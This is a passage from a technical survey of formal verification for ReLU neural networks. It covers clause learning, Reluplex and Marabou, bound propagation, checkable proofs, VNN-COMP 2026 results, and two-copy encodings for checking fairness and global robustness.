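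With only two ReLUs, the learned clause saves nothing over trying the other branch, but it helps in larger networks. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, states the rule behind it: if a set of phase choices makes the linear constraints infeasible, at least one of the choices is wrong, and the solver may add a clause that rules out that combination. Suppose a network has 40 ReLUs and the solver reaches a contradiction after guessing 30 phases. If the contradiction needs only two of those guesses, say "unit 3 active" and "unit 17 inactive", the new clause is "unit 3 inactive or unit 17 active". It removes all $2^{38}$ patterns that contain the bad pair, including those the solver has not yet reached.

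### Reluplex, Marabou and the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, delays splitting ReLUs into cases. It builds on the simplex method, which keeps a tentative value for every variable and adjusts the values until all the linear constraints hold. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output $h$ to differ from $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum. Once the linear constraints hold, it looks for a unit with such a mismatch and repairs it by changing $z$ or $h$. The repair may push another variable out of its bounds, which simplex then corrects. If all the linear constraints hold and no mismatches remain, the solver has found a real counterexample. If one unit keeps needing repairs, Reluplex splits on it and treats its two phases as separate cases.

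In the example, simplex might start from $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, where both weighted sums are 0, and reach $y = 0.1$ by setting $h_1 = 0.6$ and $h_2 = 0$. This violates the first ReLU, whose output should be 0. Resetting $h_1$ to 0 lowers $y$ to $-0.5$, and simplex can restore $y = 0.1$ by raising $h_2$ to 0.6, but this violates the second ReLU. No sequence of repairs can succeed because no counterexample exists. After a set number of attempts, Reluplex splits on a ReLU, and both cases lead to contradictions, as in the table.

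Late splitting limits clause learning, which is a large part of what lets SMT solvers handle big formulas elsewhere. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Reluplex moves the choice between phases out of the propositional part and into the theory solver. The propositional part then has little to learn from, so the solver loses most of the benefit of clause learning.

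Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system that the "clear of conflict" property comes from. ACAS Xu has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished.

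That was a large step in 2017, but newer tools have surpassed it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than six seconds for each of the first 55, though it ran on a machine with a graphics processor (GPU).

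*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic cycle of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou first solves the linear part of the query and ignores the ReLUs. If the linear part has no solution, neither does the query. If the solution also satisfies the ReLUs, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou picks a ReLU and splits the query into two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. For each ReLU it adds a variable $a = h - z$, which can never be negative. Setting the upper limit of $a$ to 0 makes the unit active, and setting the upper limit of $h$ to 0 makes it inactive. A split therefore changes only the limits on variables and adds no equations, so it takes less computation in practice.

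Marabou also tightens bounds first to avoid splits. If $h \leq 5$ and $z \leq 7$, then $z$ cannot exceed 5, since a positive $z$ equals $h$. Enough of these deductions can determine a unit's phase, so the solver doesn't have to split on it.

### Tighter bounds mean fewer splits

The first row of the table used interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each unit without tracking how the units depend on one another. It allowed $h_1$ and $h_2$ to reach 0.5 together, even though $h_1$ reaches 0.5 only when $x_2 = 0$ and $h_2$ only when $x_2 = 1$.

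Linear bound propagation keeps track of such dependencies by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. If the weighted sum $z$ of a ReLU can range from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l} \quad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper limit is the top edge of the triangle that appeared with the mixed-integer encoding. With $l = -1$ and $u = 0.5$ it gives $h_1 \leq (z_1 + 1)/3$ and $h_2 \leq (z_2 + 1)/3$. When we add the two, $x_2$ cancels:

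$$y \;\leq\; \frac{z_1 + z_2 + 2}{3} - 0.5 \;=\; \frac{2x_1 + 1}{3} - 0.5 \;\leq\; \frac{1}{6}.$$

The bound has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.17, but it is still above 0, so the solver still has to split.

The slope $\alpha$ plays no part in that calculation, because an upper bound on $y$ needs only upper bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$. It does matter in a network that Duong and colleagues use as an illustration, which computes

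$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = q - p - 1$$

for $x_1$ between $-1$ and 1 and $x_2$ between $-2$ and 2. The claim is that $y \leq 0$. Since $p$ enters with a minus sign, an upper bound on $y$ needs a lower bound on $p$. With $\alpha = 0$ we get $y \leq 1$, which is where their solver starts before it guesses a phase. With $\alpha = 1$ we get $y \leq 1/6$. In between, $\alpha = 2/3$ gives

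$$y \;\leq\; \tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 - 1) \;\leq\; 0,$$

which proves the claim without any split. Some tools look for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search makes the bound looser but never wrong.

There is a limit to how tight bounds can be when they treat one ReLU at a time, however well one chooses the slopes. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, discuss this limit, called the convex relaxation barrier, and how joint bounds can get past it. In the accept-or-reject network, for example, $h_1 + h_2$ never exceeds 0.5 when $x_1 \leq 0.5$. A solver given this bound would immediately conclude $y \leq 0$. But computing joint bounds for every unit of a large network is slow, so Shmuel and Katz compute them for only a few, chosen by the same rules of thumb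 that a solver uses to decide where to split. On networks for handwritten digits, this addition let Marabou solve 49 per cent more queries in 17 per cent less time.

### Clause learning and branch and bound

Duong and colleagues' solver, NeuralSAT, returns to the full DPLL(T) loop but uses bound propagation inside the theory solver. After each guess, it recomputes the bounds. If they exclude a counterexample, NeuralSAT learns a clause. If they leave another unit only one possible phase, it fixes that phase without guessing. From time to time it also restarts, dropping all its guesses but keeping the learned clauses, and begins again in a different order. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together raised the number of problems solved by 53 per cent on one hard benchmark.

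Branch-and-bound tools use the same bounds but organise the search differently. The best known is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. These tools keep a list of open subproblems and compute bounds for each. They discard those whose bounds prove the claim and split the rest. In the basic version, a discarded subproblem yields no clause that could help with the others. But this keeps the subproblems independent, so a GPU can process a large batch of them at once.

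The α in the name refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to a way of using the splits themselves. Take the branch where $h_2$ is active, so $z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is not negative. Looking only at the ranges of the inputs, $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$ could be as high as 0.5. But adding a positive multiple of $z_2$ can only raise the right-hand side, so for any $\beta \geq 0$

$$z_1 \;\leq\; x_1 - x_2 + \beta(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

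With $\beta = 1$ the right side is $2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 0, so $h_1$ must be inactive, as in the table. The tool can deduce this without a separate linear-programming solver.

A tool can split the input region instead of a ReLU. In the example, cutting at $x_2 = 0.5$ works just as well, because $z_2 \leq 0$ below the cut and $z_1 \leq 0$ above it, and interval arithmetic then gives $y \leq 0$ on both sides. Input splitting works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but an image has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bounds.

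The two families have become less distinct. Recent versions of α,β-CROWN add cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values. Some of these are inferred from branches the solver has already explored, and they serve much the same purpose as learned clauses.

### Proofs that another program can check

All these tools are complicated programs, and most use floating-point arithmetic. A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting an UNSAT result requires trusting that the solver closed every branch correctly.

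Isac and colleagues work with a version of Marabou that writes down a proof. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search, in which every fork is a split and every end point is a contradiction. To justify an end point, the solver uses Farkas' lemma. It says that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get something plainly false. In the branch where $h_2$ is inactive, adding the output equation and the bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ is enough:

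$$0 < y = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5 \leq 0.5 + 0 - 0.5 = 0.$$

The solver stores only the multipliers. A checker, which is a far simpler program than the solver, repeats the additions and confirms that the forks cover every case.

The bound $h_1 \leq 0.5$ in that line needs its own justification because it comes from a ReLU, not from the linear constraints. The proof therefore includes a lemma showing that $z_1 \leq 0.5$ and $h_1 \leq 0.5$. Solvers record many such lemmas during a run because there is no way to know in advance which ones will matter. A solver that starts by bounding every unit would also record $h_2 \leq 0.5$ here, although neither branch needs it. On ACAS Xu, the average proof contained about 302,000 lemmas and end points.

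To make the proofs smaller, Isac and colleagues work backwards from each contradiction and keep only the lemmas it depends on. They then check whether they can remove any of those too. In one of their examples, the contradiction requires a sum below 0, and the sum is $-2$. Replacing a lemma's bound with the looser original one raises the sum to $-1$, which is still a contradiction, so they can remove the lemma. Across six sets of networks, their best method reduced the average proof size by 37 to 82 per cent and the average checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. Verification took up to about 20 per cent longer.

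The saving allowed many more queries on ACAS Xu to finish. The original proof-producing version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries. After the researchers added the backward analysis, none ran out of memory, although 29 hit the five-hour time limit, and the number of proved properties rose from 82 to 107. In one case the solver's proof may have failed the check, which Isac and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. Proofs are meant to expose such faults. However, a proof covers only the real-valued formula, so it does not address differences between that formula and the floating-point program.

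These guarantees also take far longer to obtain than verdicts alone. The six sets included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou ran reasonably well. The largest network had seven layers of 250 ReLUs.

### Where the tools stand in 2026

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition, runs all the tools on machines that cost the same to rent. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout earned 0. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

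| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN lost points on only three of the 24 benchmarks. All three were among the seven that its own team proposed, so proposing benchmarks doesn't seem to have given it an advantage. The two developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months.

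NeuralSAT's fourth place reflects its penalties more than its clause learning. Wrong answers or missing counterexamples reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks. If it had returned "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and come third.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the claim by bound propagation alone, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones. It solved 46 per cent of the queries without splitting, on a machine without a GPU. Nearly half of this test set can therefore be solved without searching over phases, and the best tools' advantage comes from the remaining queries.

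The results vary a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 98% |
| 3-SAT formulas as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Text filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 69% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% | 32% |
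| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 83% |

The 3-SAT networks use the same kind of construction that software verifiers struggled with in the study by Manino and colleagues, where the best tool got no further than formulas with 8 variables. Here the formulas have up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. The comparison is not quite fair, because these tools work on the real-valued network rather than its floating-point code, but it shows how much it helps when a solver handles ReLUs explicitly.

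The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The tools did better on VGG-16 than on transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 queries change a single pixel, which leaves most units with a fixed phase, whereas transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Binarized networks were also hard to verify. On three of them, trained to recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 queries, but no tool proved any property.

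### What counts as a correct answer

Before 2026, the organisers allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount. In the accept-or-reject network, $x_1 = 0.5001$ and $x_2 = 0$ give $y = 0.0001$, so with a tolerance of 0.0001 this input would be accepted as a counterexample to a true claim. One tool could prove the claim and another could refute it, and the rules would accept both results.

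Now the input has to lie exactly inside the region. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the result against the output constraints. If the output violates the constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that answered UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because ONNX Runtime also rounds.

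UNSAT answers get much less scrutiny. The competition does not ask for proofs, so an UNSAT answer stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which placed twelfth, samples the network's outputs and answers UNSAT if it finds no violation in the range it has seen. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet the tool got full marks on two benchmarks. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 queries as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT may be better at transformers, but the score isn't enough to establish that, particularly as the tool received ten penalties elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

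### How large the networks and regions are

Certified training makes a network's robustness easier to prove, but a verifier can still run out of time. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 queries (2,994) timed out.

Timeouts can make it unclear which network is better. The tool checked whether two of the classifiers keep the same answer when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. It proved the smaller network correct and robust on 66.0 per cent of the images and the wider one on 60.3 per cent, but it timed out on 6.6 per cent for the smaller network and 14.3 per cent for the wider one. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 66.0 to 72.6 per cent for the smaller network and from 60.3 to 74.6 per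 cent for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust.

Most image queries in the competition cover regions of this size, which allow only a barely visible change to one chosen picture. A benchmark about camera movement covers shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Queries that cover every input a network could receive exist mainly for small controllers. One set of safety certificates for control systems uses networks with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of its queries.

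Large language models are far outside this range. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one of the standard components to make them easier to verify. The benchmark closest to language models is safeNLP, which includes tasks such as detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a classifier with 128 hidden units then reads. The formula includes the classifier but not the language model, and the proof covers a box of such lists around a sentence and its paraphrases.

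## Checking sensitivity by comparing two inputs

Every query so far concerned a single run of the network, so a counterexample was a single input, but some properties compare two runs. For example, a bank might want to know whether its network could ever give two loan applicants different answers only because one is a man and the other a woman. A counterexample has to be a pair of inputs, because one rejected application doesn't show whether the network would have rejected the other applicant too. Computer scientists call properties that relate several runs hyperproperties, and a hyperproperty that a single pair of runs can refute is a 2-safety property.

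### What "sensitive" can mean

People use "sensitivity" for at least four properties, which differ in what may change and by how much. In the formulas below, $c(x)$ is the class the network assigns to input $x$.

Local robustness concerns small noise around one fixed input $a$:

$$\forall x' : \; \lVert x' - a \rVert \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; c(x') = c(a).$$

Because $a$ is fixed, one can compute its class in advance, and a counterexample is a single input $x'$.

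Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, also study noise on a single input node. Node $i$ is insensitive at the input $a$ if

$$\forall \eta : \; |\eta| \leq \Delta \;\Rightarrow\; c(a + \eta e_i) = c(a),$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. At $(0.9, 0.5)$, the second input of the accept-or-reject network is insensitive to noise of any size, because the network accepts every input whose $x_1$ is above 0.75.

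Their tool FANNet+, the successor to FANNet, estimates this property indirectly. It adds noise to several nodes at once, collects the noise patterns that change the class (counterexamples), and examines the noise on each node in those patterns. One test network used five genetic attributes to distinguish two types of leukaemia. Few of its counterexamples had positive noise on the fifth node, so Naseer and colleagues call that node relatively insensitive to positive noise. The original FANNet had found no counterexamples with positive noise on that node, but it was much slower and collected fewer counterexamples overall.

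This method can also make a node look sensitive when it isn't. At radius 0.2 around $(0.9, 0.5)$, the accept-or-reject network's output class changes whenever $x_1$ is between 0.7 and 0.75, regardless of $x_2$. The counterexamples therefore contain every amount of positive and negative noise on $x_2$, even though noise on $x_2$ alone never changes the class.

Global robustness extends local robustness to small changes anywhere in the input space:

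$$\forall x \, \forall x' : \; \lVert x - x' \rVert \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; c(x) = c(x').$$

Feature sensitivity concerns changes of any size, but only in a chosen set of features $F$. A network is sensitive to $F$ if

$$\exists x \, \exists x' : \; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin F} x_i = x'_i\Big) \;\land\; c(x) \neq c(x').$$

Unlike the other three formulas, which describe the absence of a fault, this one describes the fault itself. To show that a network is insensitive to $F$, a solver therefore has to prove that no pair of inputs satisfies this formula.

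### Individual fairness

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) calls a network individually fair if it always gives the same prediction to two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as race, sex or age. This is insensitivity to $F$, where $F$ is the protected attributes. The definition also requires the two people to differ in at least one protected attribute, but this doesn't affect which networks count as fair, since a network always gives identical inputs the same output.

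When there are several protected attributes, the definition covers pairs that differ in at least one of them, but Biswas and Rajan's printed formula requires the pair to differ in all of them. If the protected attributes were race and sex, a solver using that formula would miss two women who receive different predictions because of their race.

A relaxed version, called ε-fairness, also lets the other attributes differ slightly, for example ages by up to five years. This requirement is much stronger than it looks, because a network can meet it only if age never affects its decisions. Suppose the prediction for a man would change between ages 40 and 41. The prediction for an otherwise identical woman of 41 must then differ from the man's at one of those two ages, and either difference counts as a violation.

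Even the basic version has a serious limitation as a standard of fairness. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that a developer can satisfy it trivially by withholding the protected attribute from the network. The network may still discriminate through correlated attributes, such as postcode.

### Two copies in one formula

To search for a pair, we write the network into the formula twice, with separate variables for each copy. This technique, called self-composition, comes from computer security, where people use it to check whether a secret input can influence a public output.

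Take $x_2$ as the chosen feature of the accept-or-reject network. The copies share $x_1$, and a prime marks the variables of the second copy:

$$\begin{aligned}
& 0 \leq x_1 \leq 1, \quad 0 \leq x_2 \leq 1, \quad 0 \leq x'_2 \leq 1 \\
& h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5 \\
& h'_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x'_2), \quad h'_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x'_2 - 1), \quad y' = h'_1 + h'_2 - 0.5 \\
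& y > 0, \quad y' \leq 0
\end{aligned}$$

The last line requires the network to accept the first input and reject the second. We don't need the opposite case, because swapping the names of the two copies turns it into this one.

The formula is satisfiable. At $x_1 = 0.7$, $x_2 = 0$ gives $y = 0.2$ and $x'_2 = 0.5$ gives $y' = -0.1$, so the decision flips. The decision can flip exactly when $0.5 < x_1 \le 0.75$. In that range, $x_2 = 0$ gives $x_1 - 0.5$, which is positive, and $x_2 = 0.5$ gives $2x_1 - 1.5$, which is zero or negative. The network always rejects below this range and always accepts above it.

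Some of these flips are between outputs very close to zero, which a user may not care about. We can exclude them by requiring $y \geq m$ and $y' \leq -m$ for some margin $m$. For a given $x_1$ in the range, the highest possible output is $x_1 - 0.5$ and the lowest is $2x_1 - 1.5$, so a flip survives if

$$m \leq x_1 - 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad m \leq 1.5 - 2x_1.$$

The first limit rises with $x_1$ and the second falls. They meet at $x_1 = 2/3$, where both equal 1/6. The query is therefore unsatisfiable for any margin above 1/6.

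Self-composition doubles the number of ReLUs, which can square the number of activation patterns. The two-copy formula above has 16 combinations, but only 14 are possible because when the copies share $x_1$, one copy can't have both units active while the other has neither active. For a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, the maximum number of patterns rises from $2^{300}$ to $2^{600}$.

A solver can also lose precision if it bounds each copy of the network separately. In the accept-or-reject network, $y$ and $y'$ each range from $-0.5$ to 0.5, so separate bounds only show that they differ by at most 1. But if no coordinate differs by more than 0.1 between the two inputs, the outputs differ by at most 0.2. Specialised encodings therefore track the differences between matching units in the two copies.

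### Why plain global robustness fails

No useful classifier with continuous inputs satisfies the plain definition of global robustness. We can mark points along the line from an input that the network accepts to one that it rejects, each less than $\varepsilon$ from the next. Since the class changes along the way, two neighbouring points must have different classes, and they form a counterexample. In the accept-or-reject network, $(0.75, 0.5)$ and $(0.7501, 0.5)$ are such a pair.

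The argument works for every $\varepsilon$ above 0 and only requires a connected domain, meaning that one can move continuously from any input to any other. On such a domain, a network is globally robust only if it gives every input the same class. Feature insensitivity doesn't have this problem, because the two inputs must have equal values for the features outside $F$. For example, a network that ignores $x_2$ can still change its answer when $x_1$ changes.

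Boetius and Leue describe several ways to repair the definition. One limits how much the network's scores may change between nearby inputs, whether or not the predicted class changes. Another gives the network an extra class that means "not robust here" and exempts any pair in which the network assigns that class to either input.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, instead use the confidence of the network, which is its largest softmax output. A network is robust for the confidence threshold $\kappa$ and the tolerances $\varepsilon_i$ if

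$$\forall x \, \forall x' : \; \Big(\bigwedge_i d(x_i, x'_i) \leq \varepsilon_i\Big) \land \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; c(x) = c(x').$$

For two numbers, $d$ is their absolute difference. For two categories, it is 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. The class may now change near a decision boundary, provided the network's confidence is low there.

We can apply this to the accept-or-reject network by treating $y$ as the score for "accept" and 0 as the score for "reject". Softmax then gives "accept" the probability $1/(1 + e^{-y})$. With a tolerance of 0.1, $y$ changes by at most 0.2, so an input with $y$ above 0.2 or below $-0.2$ keeps its class. An output of 0.2 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.55, which is therefore the lowest confidence threshold at which the network is robust. At a threshold just below that, pairs of inputs close to $(0.85, 0.5)$ and $(0.75, 0.5)$ are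 counterexamples.

Athavale and colleagues use the same formula for fairness, except that the protected attributes must differ and only the others must be close. If $x_2$ is the protected attribute in our network, the property fails at every confidence threshold that some input exceeds. At $x_1 = 0.51$, the network barely accepts when $x_2 = 0$, with $y = 0.01$, but rejects when $x_2 = 0.5$, with $y = -0.48$ and a confidence of about 0.618. Moving $x_1$ closer to 0.5 brings this confidence as close as we like to 0.622, the highest the network ever reaches. The margin of 1/6 excluded all flips because it applied to both outputs, whereas the confidence threshold applies to only one of the two inputs.

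At a threshold of 0.65 the network passes, but only because it doesn't have that much confidence on any input. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can satisfy their property vacuously. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that calibration, which aims to match confidence to accuracy, is a separate field of research.

### Fitting softmax into a linear solver

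Softmax contains exponentials, so Athavale and colleagues had to approximate it before they could use Marabou. They first rewrite the softmax output for class $i$ as a sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_i - L_i)}}, \qquad L_i = \log \sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}.$$

With $n$ classes, $L_i$ lies between the largest score among the other classes and that score plus $\log(n-1)$. Replacing $L_i$ with this upper limit gives a confidence that is never higher than the true one. The sigmoid is then replaced with 35 straight segments, each within $\delta = 0.005$ of it.

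For scores of 2, 0 and $-10$, the true confidence is 0.881 and the approximation, before the error from the segments, gives 0.787. In the worst case the approximation is too low by

$$\frac{n - 2}{(\sqrt{n-1} + 1)^2} + 2\delta.$$

The first term is 0 for two classes, about 0.172 for three, 0.333 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a network at the threshold $\kappa$, the solver therefore has to search at $\kappa$ minus this error. The certificate is sound if the solver finds no pair, but any pair it finds may be spurious, because the real confidence could be below $\kappa$. The loss of precision limits the method to networks with two to five outputs.

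Marabou also lacks some of the operations in the definition. It can compute the largest of several numbers but can't identify which one is largest. Athavale and colleagues therefore run a separate query for each class $i$, in which $i$ is the top class for the first input but not for the second. Marabou has no if-then-else construct either, so they select the correct segment of the sigmoid with combinations of minimum and maximum.

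They tested the method on four networks with up to 50 units each. The German Credit network rates credit risks, the Adult network predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, the COMPAS network predicts reoffending, and the Law School network predicts who will pass the bar exam. Their fairness results cover two of the four:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
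|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proved fair | 10 s |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved fair | 11 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved fair | 171 min |

The COMPAS network has three outputs, so its counterexamples needed checking. The researchers ran the real network on a counterexample for ethnicity, and the network's confidence was 0.969. They conclude that the network is fair at confidence levels above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and they leave the range in between undecided. Despite its certificate, the network is hardly fair in the ordinary sense, because it can be 96.9 per cent confident in a decision that depends on ethnicity.

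A binary search over thresholds showed in 45 seconds that the German Credit network is robust at thresholds above 0.75. The other three networks are robust at every threshold above 0.5, and the proofs took 50 seconds or less.

That last result may reflect how simple the networks are. With two outputs, the confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes only exact ties. A proof at that threshold is in effect a proof of plain global robustness, which requires that the real-valued inputs never change the class. Thresholds slightly above 0.5 are almost as strict. The Adult network is right 77 per cent of the time, but about three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a network that always predicted this would do almost as well.

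### Splitting the input space and removing units

Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, checks individual fairness without a confidence threshold. They collected 25 networks with between 10 and 318 units for the Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing datasets, 16 of them from the data-science site Kaggle. When they gave the two-copy formulas directly to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, it reached a result for only one network within 30 hours.

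Fairify makes the formulas smaller in three steps:

1. It cuts the range of each attribute into pieces of limited length and treats each combination of pieces as a separate query. This produced 510 queries per network for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult.
2. Within each piece of the input space, it computes an upper bound on every unit's weighted sum. A unit whose bound is at most 0 always outputs 0 there, so Fairify removes it. For units that this test doesn't settle, it calls the solver on one unit at a time, using the bounds of the previous layer.
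3. If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and removes further units that were never active and seem unlikely to become so.

The second step doesn't change the network's output anywhere in the piece. The third step might, so its result applies only to the smaller network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers could deploy the smaller network instead of the original, and they saw no loss of accuracy from the removals.

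The first step is sound only if both members of every pair fall into the same piece. If a tool cut ages into 20 to 29 and 30 to 39, it would never compare someone aged 29 with someone aged 30. The tool therefore must not cut the protected attribute's range. The main experiment met this condition because no protected attribute had a range long enough to cut.

With 30 minutes per network, Fairify settled 19 of the 25 and found a violation in all 19. Biswas and Rajan then ran it on the other six for an hour each, using smaller pieces, and found violations in three more. The last three remained undecided, so Fairify proved none of the 25 networks fair.

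This is partly because a violation in one piece is enough to show that a network is unfair, whereas proving it fair requires proving every piece fair. On each Adult network, Fairify checked fewer than 5 per cent of the pieces in the first half hour. For one German Credit network with 24 units, it checked all 201 pieces, proved 199 fair and found violations in the other two. A verdict of "unfair" therefore doesn't show how common flips are.

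The relaxed queries produced slightly more violations. Within an hour, Fairify found a counterexample for 21 of the 25 networks on one set of these queries and for 22 on another. One query treated people as similar even if their marital status differed, so a network could satisfy it only by ignoring marital status as well as race.

### Networks made of logic gates

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to check. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses networks in which every unit is a logic gate, such as "and" or "exclusive or", with two true/false inputs. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible operations, so gradient descent can adjust the weights. Afterwards, each gate keeps a single operation, and the network becomes a propositional formula.

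The inputs also have to be true/false values. For numbers, Kresse and colleagues use a thermometer encoding, which divides the range into at most 20 buckets and switches on more bits as the number rises. They measure the distance between two values by counting the bits that differ. Each class has its own block of output bits, and the network predicts the class with the most ones. The confidence is that class's share of all the ones, so a class with 40 of the 50 ones has a confidence of 0.8. A SAT solver can compare these counts exactly, without approximating softmax.

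They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on the same four datasets as Athavale and colleagues, plus a version of Adult with five income brackets. For fairness with respect to gender and ethnicity, they searched for the lowest safe confidence threshold with an eight-hour limit. The search succeeded for every network except German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Enlarging the output layer slowed the solver far more than enlarging the earlier layers. On Adult, the largest networks reached an accuracy of about 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the ReLU network that Athavale and colleagues checked.

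Kresse and colleagues also tested whether any input reaches the threshold they found, which Athavale and colleagues had not done. For fairness, at least one input always reached it. For robustness on Adult with tolerances of four or five buckets, no input did, so those certificates are vacuous.

The speeds can't be compared directly. When Kresse and colleagues tried to reproduce the earlier experiments, some queries took minutes, although the published times were mostly under a minute, and correspondence with the original researchers did not resolve the difference. The approach also applies only to networks built from gates, so a bank couldn't use it to check a ReLU network it already has.

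### Relational queries in standard tools

Most verifiers accept one network with one input, so queries about pairs of inputs are awkward to express. Biswas and Rajan tried to run their fairness queries on existing tools through a common interface but failed for this reason.

Boetius and Leue get around the restriction by building one larger network. A small network at the front turns a single list of numbers into the inputs to be compared, the original network processes each of them, and a small network at the end outputs a number that is at least 0 exactly when the property holds. An ordinary verifier then only has to prove that this number is never negative. The added networks need no training because their weights can be set by hand.

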